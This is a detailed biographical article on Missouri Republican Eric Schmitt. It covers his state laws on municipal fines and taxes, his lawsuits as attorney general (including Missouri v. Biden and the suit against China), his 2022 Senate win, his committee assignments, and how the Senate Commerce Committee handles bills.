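# Eric Schmitt: career from Missouri state office to the US Senate Commerce Committee

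## Education, the Missouri Senate and the state treasurer's office, 1997–2019

Eric Schmitt (born 1975) is an American lawyer and Republican politician who has represented his home state of Missouri in the US Senate since January 2023. He was previously an alderman in the St. Louis suburb of Glendale (2005–2008), a state senator (2009–2017), state treasurer (2017–2019) and state attorney general (2019–2023). As attorney general, he was the state's chief legal officer, with the power to sue and defend cases in its name.

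Schmitt earned a degree in political science at Truman State University in 1997 and a law degree at Saint Louis University in 2000. He was an editor of the law review there and later taught a course on American civics, according to his Senate office's biography. He joined the Missouri bar in 2000 and became a partner at Lathrop & Gage in Clayton, the seat of St. Louis County. While practising law, he served on Glendale's city council as one of two aldermen for the third ward. Glendale is one of about 90 municipalities in the county, many of which have run their own police forces and courts. Schmitt's best-known state laws concern how these municipalities raise money.

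### Missouri's state offices

Missouri's legislature, the General Assembly, is part-time and sits from January to mid-May. It has 34 senators and 163 representatives, and nobody may serve more than eight years in either chamber, which for a senator means two terms. Two thirds of the members of each chamber can override a governor's veto. Voters elect the treasurer and the attorney general separately from the governor, so these officers can belong to a different party from the governor.

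In 2008 Schmitt won the 15th Senate district, in central and western St. Louis County, by 54.7 percent to 45.3. In 2012 he had no opponent in the primary or the general election. Vote Smart lists him as chair of the Republican majority's caucus from 2013 and as a former chair of the committee on jobs, economic development and local government. His bills on fines and ticket quotas all went through that committee. Jay Nixon, a Democrat, was governor for all eight of Schmitt's years in the chamber, so a Republican bill needed either Nixon's signature or a two-thirds majority.

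### Fines and ticket quotas

Missouri had long limited the share of a town's revenue that could come from traffic fines, and in 2014 the limit was 30 percent. That August a police officer in Ferguson, a city of about 21,000 people in St. Louis County, shot and killed Michael Brown, and the unrest that followed drew attention to the city's court as well as its police. For fiscal year 2015, Ferguson budgeted $3.09 million in revenue from fines and fees, about 23 percent of its $13.26 million in general revenue. The city's finance director had written about balancing red-light cameras against highway ticketing to bring the total as close as possible to the legal limit.

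Schmitt called this "taxation by citation". The bill he described in a February 2015 release on the Missouri Senate website would have set the main limit at 10 percent. Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), which Nixon signed in July, was looser. Starting in 2016, it lowered the limit to 20 percent statewide and 12.5 percent in St. Louis County, according to the Missouri Senate's official summary, *SB 5 Modifies distribution of traffic fines and court costs* (2015). The law capped the combined fine and court costs for a minor traffic violation at $300. It also barred judges from jailing people for most such violations, or for failing to pay, unless they had violated probation.

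A town that went over the limit had to send the excess to the state, which passed it on to local schools. If the town kept the money, it lost local sales tax revenue and its court lost its pending cases. Its residents would also vote on whether to dissolve it, which required 60 percent approval.

The bill drew support from both left and right. According to a Missouri House of Representatives summary, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Missouri Alliance for Freedom both testified in favor at the House hearing, and supporters argued that the municipal courts had become poverty traps. Opponents said the courts existed for public safety, not revenue, and filled a gap in law enforcement. Ferguson's budget is hard to reconcile with that defense, though the defense may have been fair to some towns.

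SB 5's limit covered only traffic fines, so a town could make up the lost revenue by ticketing residents for other things, such as tall grass, for which Ferguson charged between $77 and $102. Schmitt's follow-up bill, SB 572, put fines for municipal ordinance violations under the same limit. It passed the Senate 25 to 6 on January 28, 2016, according to LegiScan's *MO SB572* (2016). Local officials attacked it at a House hearing in March, Matthews reported in *Bill Proposes to Cap Municipal Court Fines* (2016). The two chambers agreed on a text after two rounds of negotiation, and Nixon signed the bill in June.

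The final version also lowered the maximum for minor traffic violations from $300 to $225. For ordinance violations, it set a scale from $200 for a first offense to $450 for a fourth within twelve months. It also made dissolving a town easier by requiring only a simple majority of voters, according to the Missouri Senate's *SB 572 Modifies various provisions regarding municipalities located in St. Louis County* (2016).

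Winona, a small city in southeast Missouri, shows how the limit works. An audit by the Missouri State Auditor (2018) put its general operating revenue for 2016 at $252,789 and its takings from violations at $72,545:

- 20 percent of $252,789 is $50,558, the most the city could keep.
- $72,545 minus $50,558 is $21,987, the amount it owed the state for schools.

Under the old 30 percent limit, Winona could have kept up to $75,837 and would have owed nothing. The city had sent nothing because it had reported revenue of $2,275,468, about nine times the auditor's figure, which made the fines seem a tiny share of the total. What a town owes therefore depends heavily on what it counts as revenue. The statutory definition, in Justia's *Section 479.350 Definitions* (2016), excludes grants and any sales taxes set aside for a particular purpose.

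In 2017, after twelve municipalities and two taxpayers sued, the Missouri Supreme Court struck down SB 5's stricter limit for St. Louis County, along with a set of minimum standards for the county's towns and police. Missouri's constitution restricts "special" laws, which single out particular places, and SB 5 applied the 12.5 percent limit to any charter county with more than 950,000 inhabitants, a description that fits only St. Louis County. The ruling left a uniform limit of 20 percent, according to Justia's *Section 479.359* (2023).

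Two years later, in another case, the same court adopted a test that is easier for such laws to pass. Schmitt, by then attorney general, asked a trial judge to let the state enforce the county rules again. The judge agreed in December 2020, according to Lippmann's *Court Ruling Revives Limits On Fines And Fees, Police Standards* (2020). The supreme court threw out that ruling in 2022, and the state's final defeat came in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025). The judges held that a change in case law does not by itself reopen a final judgment, and the state had never challenged the declaration that the county rules were void. They added that the legislature could pass the rules again.

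It is less clear whether defendants are better off. *Fines and Fees in Flux* (2024), a statistical study of sentencing in St. Louis before and after legislation on court fines, found that fees for Black defendants fell and average fines for white defendants rose, but the racial gap in total charges remained. This is not so surprising, because a limit on the total a town can collect does not determine who pays it.

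Schmitt's other policing law targeted traffic ticket quotas. In the Missouri Senate's *Schmitt Sponsors Legislation to Ban Traffic Ticket Quotas*, he cited a letter from the mayor of Edmundson, another St. Louis County town, to its police linking their ticket-writing to pay. It was already a misdemeanor to order a St. Louis County employee to write a set number of tickets, except for officers who did only traffic work. SB 765 of 2016 extended the offense to every local government in the state and removed the exception. It also made it a crime to order an officer to write more tickets than before, according to the Missouri Senate's *SB 765 Modifies provisions relating to law enforcement officers and political subdivisions* (2016). Schmitt sponsored the bill with Jamilah Nasheed, a Democrat from St. Louis, and the Senate passed it unanimously, the Associated Press (2016) reported. As attorney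 general, he later sued the city of Marshfield over ticket quotas.

### Disability laws

Schmitt has a son with autism and other disabilities, which his office gives as his reason for entering politics. In 2010, his second year in the Missouri Senate, he supported a bill that required health insurers to pay up to $40,000 a year for applied behavior analysis, an intensive therapy that teaches autistic people skills in small, rewarded steps. Without such a mandate, insurers could exclude the therapy, and families had to pay for it themselves.

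In 2015 he worked on a law that let Missourians open tax-exempt savings accounts for relatives with disabilities. Congress had authorized these accounts, called ABLE accounts, the year before. Disabled people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with little money, generally lose it once they have more than $2,000 in savings, but the first $100,000 in an ABLE account does not count toward that limit. Nixon signed the bill, and the state treasurer became responsible for running the program. Schmitt was elected treasurer the following year.

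### Tax cuts

Schmitt's first large tax law ended Missouri's corporate franchise tax, which companies owed on their assets or capital whether or not they made a profit. He called the tax "a disincentive to invest or to expand", according to May's *Senate Gives Final Approval to Phase Out Corporate Franchise Tax* (2011). The legislature had already exempted companies with less than $10 million in assets, so the benefit went to larger firms. SB 19, which Nixon signed in April 2011, phased the tax out over five years from 2012. Until the tax ended, the law capped each company's bill at the 2010 amount, according to *Missouri Enacts Legislation to Phase Out Franchise Tax* (2011), by the tax consultancy Ryan. Schmitt also proposed a bill to halve the corporate income tax, from 6.25 percent to 3.125 percent. Ishmael praised it in *Finally, A Bill That Promotes Growth*, but it did not become law.

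The 2014 income tax cut was a bigger fight, and Schmitt's part in it is easy to overstate. KCUR (2014), a Kansas City radio station, identified the chief sponsor as Will Kraus, another Republican senator. Some accounts name Schmitt as the sponsor, and his Senate office credits him with two of the largest tax cuts in the state's history. Every Republican senator, including Schmitt, voted to override Nixon's veto of the bill.

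The law lowered the top rate of personal income tax from 6 percent to 5.5 percent in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, starting in 2017 at the earliest. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *SS#3 SCS SBs 509 & 496*, each step required the state's general revenue in the last fiscal year to exceed the highest figure from the three years before it by at least $150 million. If that earlier high was $8 billion, for example, revenue had to be just under 2 percent higher. The law also phased in a deduction of up to a quarter of business income for owners of many small businesses. The Tax Foundation, a research group that usually favors lower rates, called this deduction a "gimmick".

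Nixon had vetoed a similar bill in 2013, and he vetoed this one too. The Senate overrode him by 23 votes to 8 and the House by 109 to 46, Ishmael reported in *We Have A Tax Cut* (2014). Both votes were the minimum needed for an override in a Senate of 34 members and a House of 163.

Critics thought the state could not afford the tax cut. Legislative staff estimated that it would eventually reduce revenue by more than $600 million a year, according to Missouri Digital News. Amy Blouin of the Missouri Budget Project, which opposed the bill, called the trigger "just a smokescreen". She estimated that revenue had to grow by about $250 million a year to maintain existing services, so growth of $150 million would trigger a tax cut even though the state was falling behind. She also objected that the trigger did not account for services already cut in the recession, and said it would have allowed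 tax cuts during that recession. This is possible because the trigger depends on revenue in the previous fiscal year, so a cut can take effect after the economy has worsened.

Supporters cited competition with neighboring Kansas, which had made deep income tax cuts in 2012. Schmitt and his allies had presented their own plans as a way to keep up. Supporters also pointed to the trigger, which allowed Missouri to cut taxes only after its revenue had grown. Later events partly supported the argument for the trigger. Missouri's first reduction came in 2018, a year after the earliest date in the law. Kansas, which had cut taxes at once and without a revenue test, ran into budget shortfalls and reversed most of its cuts in 2017. But the trigger controlled only when a cut began, and it did not address Blouin's objection that the $150 million threshold was too low.

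### State treasurer, 2017–2019

Term limits kept Schmitt from running for the state Senate again in 2016, so he ran for state treasurer. The incumbent, Democrat Clint Zweifel, was also term-limited. Schmitt was unopposed in the Republican primary and beat Democrat Judy Baker in the general election, 56.5 percent to 39.4 percent.

The state treasurer manages the state's bank accounts, invests cash that the state does not need immediately and returns unclaimed property to its owners. The office does not set taxes or write the budget, so treasurers who want to have an impact tend to do it through savings programs and public information, as Schmitt did.

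In 2017 Schmitt launched and ran MO ABLE, the program that put into practice the 2015 savings law he had helped create as a legislator. As with "529" college savings plans, the money is invested, and account holders owe no tax on the growth if they spend it on approved purposes. For ABLE accounts, these are disability-related costs, including housing, transport and health care.

He also set up the Show-Me Checkbook, a website where anyone can look up the state's spending, revenue, payroll, debt and cash flow. The legislature and the governor kept control of that money.

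Schmitt served half of his four-year term as treasurer. In November 2018 Missouri's attorney general, Josh Hawley, won a seat in the US Senate, and Governor Mike Parson appointed Schmitt to replace him in January 2019.

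## Attorney General of Missouri, 2019–2023

Parson appointed Schmitt to serve the last two years of Hawley's term. In November 2020, Schmitt won a full term with 59.4 percent of the vote to Democrat Rich Finneran's 37.9 percent. He served half of that term before leaving for the US Senate in January 2023.

Schmitt had far more influence over policy as attorney general than he'd had as treasurer, because an attorney general can sue without approval from the governor or the legislature. Much of the job is routine, such as defending state agencies, arguing criminal appeals and enforcing consumer law. In March 2020, for example, Schmitt sued the televangelist Jim Bakker for selling a silver solution as a treatment for COVID-19, and Bakker later agreed to refund buyers about $156,000. But Schmitt became nationally known for suing other governments, including Missouri school boards and China.

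### Suing the federal government

To challenge a federal policy, an attorney general usually sues in federal district court, arguing that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. The state can also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts the policy while the case continues. States often sue in groups, and attorneys general of both parties do this when the other party holds the White House. Farnsworth and Linford, who study relations between the states and Washington, count 160 multistate suits against the first Trump administration, a record at the time.

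To bring a claim in federal court, a party must first establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. For instance, a state can meet this test by showing that a policy costs it money. It cannot sue the federal government simply on behalf of its citizens.

One of the first national cases Schmitt took up was a lawsuit Texas brought in December 2020, asking the Supreme Court to throw out the presidential election results in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which Biden had won. Schmitt's office filed a supporting brief for Missouri and 16 other states. The office argued that officials in the four states had changed voting rules that only legislatures could change, and that this harmed voters elsewhere. Other courts had already rejected similar claims, and no evidence showed fraud on a scale that could have changed the result.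 The justices dismissed the case within four days for lack of standing, ruling that Texas had not shown a legal interest in how other states run their elections.

After Biden took office, Schmitt sued his administration 25 times in 20 months, and only Louisiana sued more often, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuits get mixed results for Missouri Senate candidate Eric Schmitt* (2022). Some of these suits failed because the harm was too uncertain. One challenged a condition in the 2021 pandemic relief act that barred states from using the money to offset tax cuts. A judge dismissed it that May as "not ripe for adjudication", according to The Missouri Times' *A look at how Schmitt has taken on the federal government as attorney general*. Ballotpedia's *Multistate lawsuits against the federal government, 2021* records that Schmitt also led twelve states in a suit against Biden's order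 that agencies consider the social cost of greenhouse gases. An appeals court held in 2022 that those states lacked standing because the order did not itself regulate anyone.

Courts considered the merits of other cases, with mixed results. Missouri and Texas sued to keep a Trump policy that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, but the Supreme Court let Biden end it. On the same day in January 2022, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for workers at health facilities that take federal money and blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers. Missouri had challenged both. Missouri was also among the states that won a 2021 order against Biden's pause on new oil and gas leases on federal land.

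Trudy Busch Valentine, Schmitt's Democratic opponent for the US Senate, said he was wasting public money on lawsuits designed for publicity. Schmitt answered that keeping the federal government in check was part of his job. Her charge is most plausible for the suits that judges dismissed before reaching the merits, but it is hard to apply to the student-loan case, which stopped one of Biden's most expensive policies.

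In August 2022 Biden announced that he would cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for most borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. The estimated cost was about $430 billion. Missouri and five other states sued in September. They argued that the law Biden relied on, which lets the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency, did not allow cancellation on this scale.

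A district judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, but an appeals court disagreed and blocked the plan. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, decided in June 2023 after Schmitt had left office, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the states. The majority held that Missouri had standing because its Higher Education Loan Authority, a public body that services federal loans, stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees, which the majority treated as a loss to the state. The dissenters objected that the authority was a separate legal entity that could have sued for itself and had chosen not to.

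### Missouri v. Biden

Schmitt's best-known case was about jawboning, or informal government pressure on private companies. He and Louisiana's attorney general, Jeff Landry, argued that federal officials had coerced or strongly encouraged online platforms to remove or demote posts about COVID-19 and elections. The First Amendment restrains the government but leaves private companies free to decide what they carry. But courts can treat a company's decision as the government's own if officials coerced the company or encouraged the decision strongly enough.

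The two states sued in Louisiana in May 2022. Five people whose posts had disappeared or lost reach joined them in August: three doctors critical of pandemic policy, the health activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, owner of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. The defendants ranged from the president to social media staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Missouri v. Biden*.

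Judge Terry Doughty let the plaintiffs collect internal messages and question officials under oath before he ruled on an injunction. Some messages were hostile. A White House official, angry that Facebook had left a post up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". White House officials also publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Other contacts were milder. The CDC sent platforms examples of false claims, and the platforms often asked it to check facts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of election misinformation, typically with a note that it would take no action in response to the company's decision.

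In July 2023, six months after Schmitt had left office, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana granted most of what the states wanted in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023). Judge Doughty barred officials at several agencies from even "encouraging" platforms to remove protected speech, which could cover a polite request. That autumn the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, narrowed the order to coercion and "significant" encouragement. It found that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, while the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged them. Senator Eric Schmitt's office (2023) called the appeals ruling "another massive victory for free speech". In October the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case.

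In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction. Because they wanted to prevent future pressure on platforms, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to a particular defendant's actions. Past restrictions mattered only as evidence of that risk. To use them as evidence, the plaintiffs had to show that a particular agency had pressed a platform about a topic before that platform restricted one of them on the same topic.

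Their evidence rarely fit this pattern. Facebook had announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a post broke no rule. Hines had the best evidence, but Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. Those contacts had also subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

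The states had less evidence. Their only example of restricted official speech was a Louisiana state representative's post about children and the COVID-19 vaccine, and they never established when Facebook acted on it. Missouri gave no example involving its own officials. The states also claimed a right to hear from their citizens online but did not identify any speaker or topic they had been unable to follow.

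Barrett added that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". For instance, Doughty had found that Twitter created a streamlined process for censorship requests after the White House bombarded it with them. But the messages he cited were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told an official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

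The majority did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that Hines had standing and that the Court should have ruled on her claim. In the *Murthy Dissent* (2024), he accepted that some of the COVID-19 posts were untrue or even dangerous, but wrote that "valuable speech was also suppressed". The two sides differed largely over how much proof to require. Barrett's test is hard to meet when pressure is informal and a platform has its own reasons to remove a post, as is usually the case with jawboning. But a looser test would let people sue the government over decisions that companies would have made anyway.

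The ruling ended the injunction but not the lawsuit. The Biden administration asked Doughty to dismiss the rest of the case, but in November 2024 he let the plaintiffs seek more evidence on standing. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. The defendants now worked for a president who agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the doctors who had sued left the case to take posts in the federal health department, one as director of the National Institutes of Health. John Sauer, who had represented Missouri in the case under Schmitt, became US solicitor general.

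The parties settled in March 2026, and Doughty signed the agreement, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. For ten years, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish platforms unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not direct or veto a platform's moderation decisions, but they may still give platforms information and call posts false.

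The decree covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. For Missouri, this means posts by state agencies and by officials acting in their official capacity, so an ordinary Missourian gains no right to enforce it. The injunction does not name the White House or the FBI, though the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced platforms. If an agency bound by the injunction violates it, the agency has 15 business days to correct the violation. After that, the court can only order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare the statement void.

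In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), the senator's office announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". This is wrong, because although the decree quotes Trump's accusation, its terms bar treating the settlement as an admission or as evidence that the plaintiffs' claims are true. Schmitt's description of the settlement as a real constraint is better supported, since a court can enforce it against later administrations. The Washington Post's editorial board also welcomed the settlement, calling it "an example that future litigants can throw back in the government's face".

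### The Google investigation

Schmitt's other major dispute with technology companies was bipartisan. In September 2019 he joined nearly every other state attorney general in an antitrust investigation of Google. It led to lawsuits, and in October 2020 Missouri joined the Justice Department's case over Google's dominance of internet search. That December it joined a Texas-led suit over online advertising. In the search case, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser.

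### The suit against China

In April 2020 Schmitt made Missouri the first state to sue China over the pandemic. He named nine defendants, including the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and alleged that they had hidden the outbreak, arrested whistleblowers and denied that the virus was contagious. Schmitt described the suit as a historic step toward accountability, but legal experts called it a publicity stunt because federal law makes foreign governments immune from most lawsuits in American courts. More than a year after filing, Missouri had not formally delivered the complaint to any defendant. The state spent $12,000 translating it into Chinese.

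Judge Stephen Limbaugh dismissed Missouri's lawsuit against China in July 2022 on grounds of immunity, as experts had predicted. But in January 2024 an appeals court revived one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment while concealing how serious the outbreak was. Immunity does not cover commercial activity abroad that has a direct effect in the United States, and buying up masks could count as such activity. China never appeared in court, and in March 2025 Limbaugh entered a default judgment of about $24 billion for Missouri.

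Schmitt's lawyers had therefore found a claim that could survive, which the critics had not expected. But most of the complaint failed, and no one argued China's side at the final stage. The judgment will be largely symbolic unless Missouri can find Chinese property that it can legally seize, and sovereign immunity protects most of what a foreign state owns.

### School and county mask rules

While suing the federal government for overreach, Schmitt also challenged local mask mandates. He had some success against St. Louis County, where a judge blocked a mask order in August 2021 after the elected county council had voted to end it. That month he also sued the school district in Columbia, in central Missouri, and asked the court to make it a test case for every district that required masks. He said parents should decide "based on science and facts", according to JURIST's *Missouri AG sues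 school district over mask requirements* (2021). A study by Missouri's own health department that autumn associated mask mandates with fewer infections and deaths, though this alone does not prove that the mandates were the cause. The judge in Columbia refused to extend the case to other districts or to suspend Columbia's mask rule, as Weinberg reported in *Judge Rules Against AG Challenge to Masks in Missouri Schools* (2021).

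A group of Missourians sued the state health department over rules that let local health officials issue orders on their own authority. In November 2021 a Cole County judge ruled that such orders violated the state constitution, which gave Schmitt a new argument against them. Schmitt's office represented the department, but he declined its director's formal request to appeal, according to Flatland's *Missouri attorney general tells schools, health departments to end COVID orders*. St. Louis County Executive Sam Page called the lawsuit a "friendly fire case" between the attorney general and the people suing the state. Jackson County, which includes most of Kansas City, tried to appeal instead, but a higher court ruled that it had asked to join too late, KCUR reported.

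Schmitt then wrote to dozens of school districts telling them to drop their mask and quarantine rules because of the Cole County decision. A lawyer for the Lee's Summit district, near Kansas City, replied that the letters had no legal effect and were "simply wrong", according to KCUR. In early 2022 Schmitt sued Lee's Summit and 46 other districts. He later dropped most of the cases, and his spokesman cited "successful litigation" and the number of districts that had already lifted their mandates, according to the Southeast Missourian's *AG Schmitt drops lawsuits against Mo. schools, St. Louis*. The threat of a suit may have persuaded some districts to lift their rules. The suits themselves ended when his office dropped them or judges dismissed them, The Salem News reported.

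The Lee's Summit school district would not let Schmitt withdraw his lawsuit. In a counterclaim, it asked Judge Marco Roldan to decide what power an attorney general has over school boards. In 2023 Roldan ruled that Schmitt had "lacked any legal authority" to intervene in the district's handling of the pandemic. He found that Schmitt was wrong to rely on the Cole County case, which concerned health departments and involved no school districts, according to News From The States' *Judge rules Missouri AG had no authority to order end of school mask mandates*. Roldan also faulted him for inviting parents to report schools, which led families to believe their districts were breaking the law. According to Call Newspapers' *Time runs out for Missouri AG to appeal ruling in school mask lawsuit*, Schmitt's successor, Andrew Bailey, let the deadline for an appeal pass.

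### Criminal justice

In 2019 Schmitt launched the SAFE Kit Initiative to reduce Missouri's backlog of untested sexual assault evidence kits. By October 2021 the initiative had examined about 2,000 kits, and thousands still awaited testing. His office also sued the city of Marshfield over ticket quotas. In a 2020 settlement, the city agreed to run a compliance program and train its officials.

He drew further criticism for opposing the release of two men whom local prosecutors had concluded were innocent. Lamar Johnson was serving a life sentence for a 1994 murder in St. Louis, largely on the word of one eyewitness. In 2019 a unit in the office of the city's prosecutor, Kimberly Gardner, reported "overwhelming evidence" of his innocence, and she asked for a new trial. Schmitt's office replied that a prosecutor had no power to request one decades after the deadline. In 2021 the Missouri Supreme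 Court ruled that state law gave Gardner no right to appeal the denial of a new trial. Later that year the legislature passed a law that let prosecutors ask a judge to overturn a wrongful conviction.

Jean Peters Baker, the prosecutor in Jackson County, used the new law to try to free Kevin Strickland, who had spent more than 40 years in prison for a triple murder in Kansas City. Schmitt's office argued that the law required an adversarial hearing, with the attorney general representing the state as a check on the local prosecutor. This concern is reasonable, since a judge who hears only from people who want the prisoner freed may miss weaknesses in the evidence. But one of the office's lawyers also said that the office believed Strickland was guilty and should stay in prison, and the office subpoenaed Baker's communications with outsiders about the case. Baker called the subpoena "harassment".

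A judge freed Strickland in November 2021. Baker then accused Schmitt's office of "prosecutorial malpractice" and called its procedural position "profoundly idiotic". Johnson's case returned to court under the same law, and Schmitt's office opposed him again. In February 2023, a month after Schmitt joined the US Senate, a judge found "clear and convincing evidence" that Johnson was not guilty and released him after 28 years in prison.

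## Election to the US Senate and committee posts

### The 2022 Senate race

Roy Blunt, a Republican who had represented Missouri in the US Senate since 2011, announced in March 2021 that he would not run again. Schmitt entered the race on March 24, less than five months after winning a full term as attorney general. In his opening speech he aligned himself with Donald Trump and attacked "the radical left". He also pledged to vote against Mitch McConnell, whom Trump disliked, for Senate Republican leader. Rex Sinquefield, one of Missouri's biggest political donors, backed Schmitt.

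Schmitt made his lawsuits against the Biden administration a major theme of the campaign. As attorney general, he could challenge Biden's policies in court, which gave him an advantage over two of his rivals, Vicky Hartzler and Billy Long. They were members of the US House, where Republicans were in the minority and could do little except vote against those policies.

The Republican primary also included Eric Greitens, a former governor who had resigned in 2018 while facing possible impeachment, and Mark McCloskey, a St. Louis lawyer who had brandished a gun at protesters in 2020. As attorney general, Schmitt had asked a court to dismiss the charges against McCloskey. The day before the vote, Trump endorsed "ERIC" in a statement and declined to say which one he meant. A third Eric, the little-known Eric McElroy, was also running. Politico reported that Trump had been undecided between Schmitt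 and Greitens until someone suggested endorsing both. Trump called both men to pledge his support, and each claimed the endorsement.

Schmitt won the primary on August 2, 2022, with 45.6 percent, more than Hartzler (22.1 percent) and Greitens (18.9 percent) combined. The endorsement he shared with a rival the day before the vote probably added little to that margin. In November he beat the Democrat, Trudy Busch Valentine, by 55.4 percent to 42.2. His share was about six points higher than Blunt's in 2016.

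### Committee posts

Schmitt's first choice of committee was Judiciary, which handles federal judges, the Justice Department and constitutional questions. But Josh Hawley, Missouri's other senator, already sat on it, and Senate Republicans do not let two senators from one state share a committee without a waiver. They refused Schmitt a waiver in January 2023, according to Roll Call's *Schmitt denied waiver to serve on Senate Judiciary* (2023). The party had lost a Senate seat in the midterms and with it a place on the committee, so another Republican would have had to step aside for him. Hawley said Schmitt could probably join later if the party gained seats.

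Schmitt joined the Armed Services Committee, the Commerce Committee and the Joint Economic Committee, a panel of senators and representatives that studies the economy and recommends policy. In his office's announcement, *Senator Schmitt Announces Committee Assignments* (2023), he said the posts would help him with "dismantling the alliance between the federal government and big tech". He had made the same complaint in *Missouri v. Biden*. On Commerce, he became ranking member, or senior minority member, of the Space and Science Subcommittee, which oversaw NASA.

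Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Hawley's prediction came true. Schmitt joined the Judiciary Committee and kept his other committee seats, as the Office of Sen. Eric Schmitt announced in *Senator Schmitt Adds Judiciary Committee in New Congress* (2024). He became chairman of Judiciary's Subcommittee on the Constitution and vice chairman of the Joint Economic Committee.

| Committee | 118th Congress (2023–2025) | 119th Congress (2025–2027) |
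|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Space and Science (ranking member); Communications, Media, and Broadband; Surface Transportation, Maritime, Freight, and Ports | Aviation, Space, and Innovation; Telecommunications and Media; Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness; Surface Transportation, Freight, Pipelines, and Safety |
| Armed Services | Cybersecurity; Emerging Threats and Capabilities; Seapower | Member |
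| Judiciary | None | Constitution (chairman) |
| Joint Economic | Member | Vice chairman |

On Commerce, however, Schmitt lost his leadership post even though his party was now in the majority. The committee cut its subcommittees from seven to six and moved space under aviation, according to Eno Transportation Weekly's *Senate Commerce (Finally) Assigns Subcommittees for New Congress*. Jerry Moran of Kansas, previously the senior Republican on aviation, became chairman of the combined panel. Schmitt is an ordinary member of four subcommittees, but not the one for consumer protection, technology and data privacy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*. His main route into AI policy at the subcommittee level is the science panel, which held a hearing on Trump's AI plan in September 2025.

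His posts will change again in January 2027, when the 120th Congress begins. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and their majority in November 2026, according to the Salina Post's *Republicans elect leaders for the 120th Congress* (2026). The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so Schmitt will have to stop chairing the Constitution subcommittee, though he could become its ranking member. The defeat may also keep him from a bigger role on the Joint Economic Committee. The committee's chairmanship alternates between the House and the Senate, according to *Schweikert to be Next Chairman of U.S. Joint Economic Committee* (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, 2025). A senator will take it next, presumably a Democrat.

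As of early December 2026, Senate Republicans had not announced new posts for Schmitt. They will have fewer committee seats to fill, the same problem that kept him off Judiciary in 2023. He now has the advantage of already being on Judiciary, but he is still one of its newer Republicans and still serves on it with Hawley.

### How the Commerce Committee handles a bill

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who has chaired the Commerce Committee since January 2025, says its jurisdiction covers 40 percent of the economy. He announced one of his own bills, the SANDBOX Act, at a September 2025 hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

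A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Cruz's bill would let an AI developer or user request a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that stood in the way. The government could grant the request for two years through a written agreement, which would have to make the applicant responsible for reducing risks to health or consumers. Cruz said this was "not a free pass", because conduct that is illegal without AI would remain illegal with it.

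Any senator can introduce a bill. The presiding officer, advised by the Senate's parliamentarian, refers it to the committee responsible for its main subject. Bills about regulating a commercial technology usually go to Commerce. The committee's chair then decides whether to take up the bill. Most bills get no further, so the SANDBOX Act benefited from having the chairman as its sponsor.

The committee or a subcommittee may then hold a hearing. Witnesses make a statement, and senators take turns questioning them, usually for about five minutes each. Senators can also send written questions afterward, and the answers go into the printed record. A hearing does not have to be about a specific bill. Cruz announced his bill at a hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan, where Schmitt was among the senators who questioned the only witness, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios.

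The next step is a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on them. The committee then votes on whether to report the bill to the full Senate. A majority of the members must be physically present for this vote. Commerce has 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats in the 119th Congress, so a vote along party lines would pass 15 to 13. If one Republican voted with the Democrats, the vote would tie 14–14 and the bill would fail. This gives an ordinary member like Schmitt, tenth on the list of Republicans, bargaining power over a partisan bill, but much less over a bill that both parties support.

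A bill reported by a committee goes on the Senate's calendar, and the majority leader decides whether to bring it to the floor. Opponents can then usually force its supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. The Senate can pass a bill much faster if nobody objects, but a single senator can block this faster route. In 2026, during a partial government shutdown, Schmitt blocked a measure to fund the Coast Guard. A bill that passes the Senate still needs the House's approval and, normally, the president's signature. If it has not become law when that Congress ends, it expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

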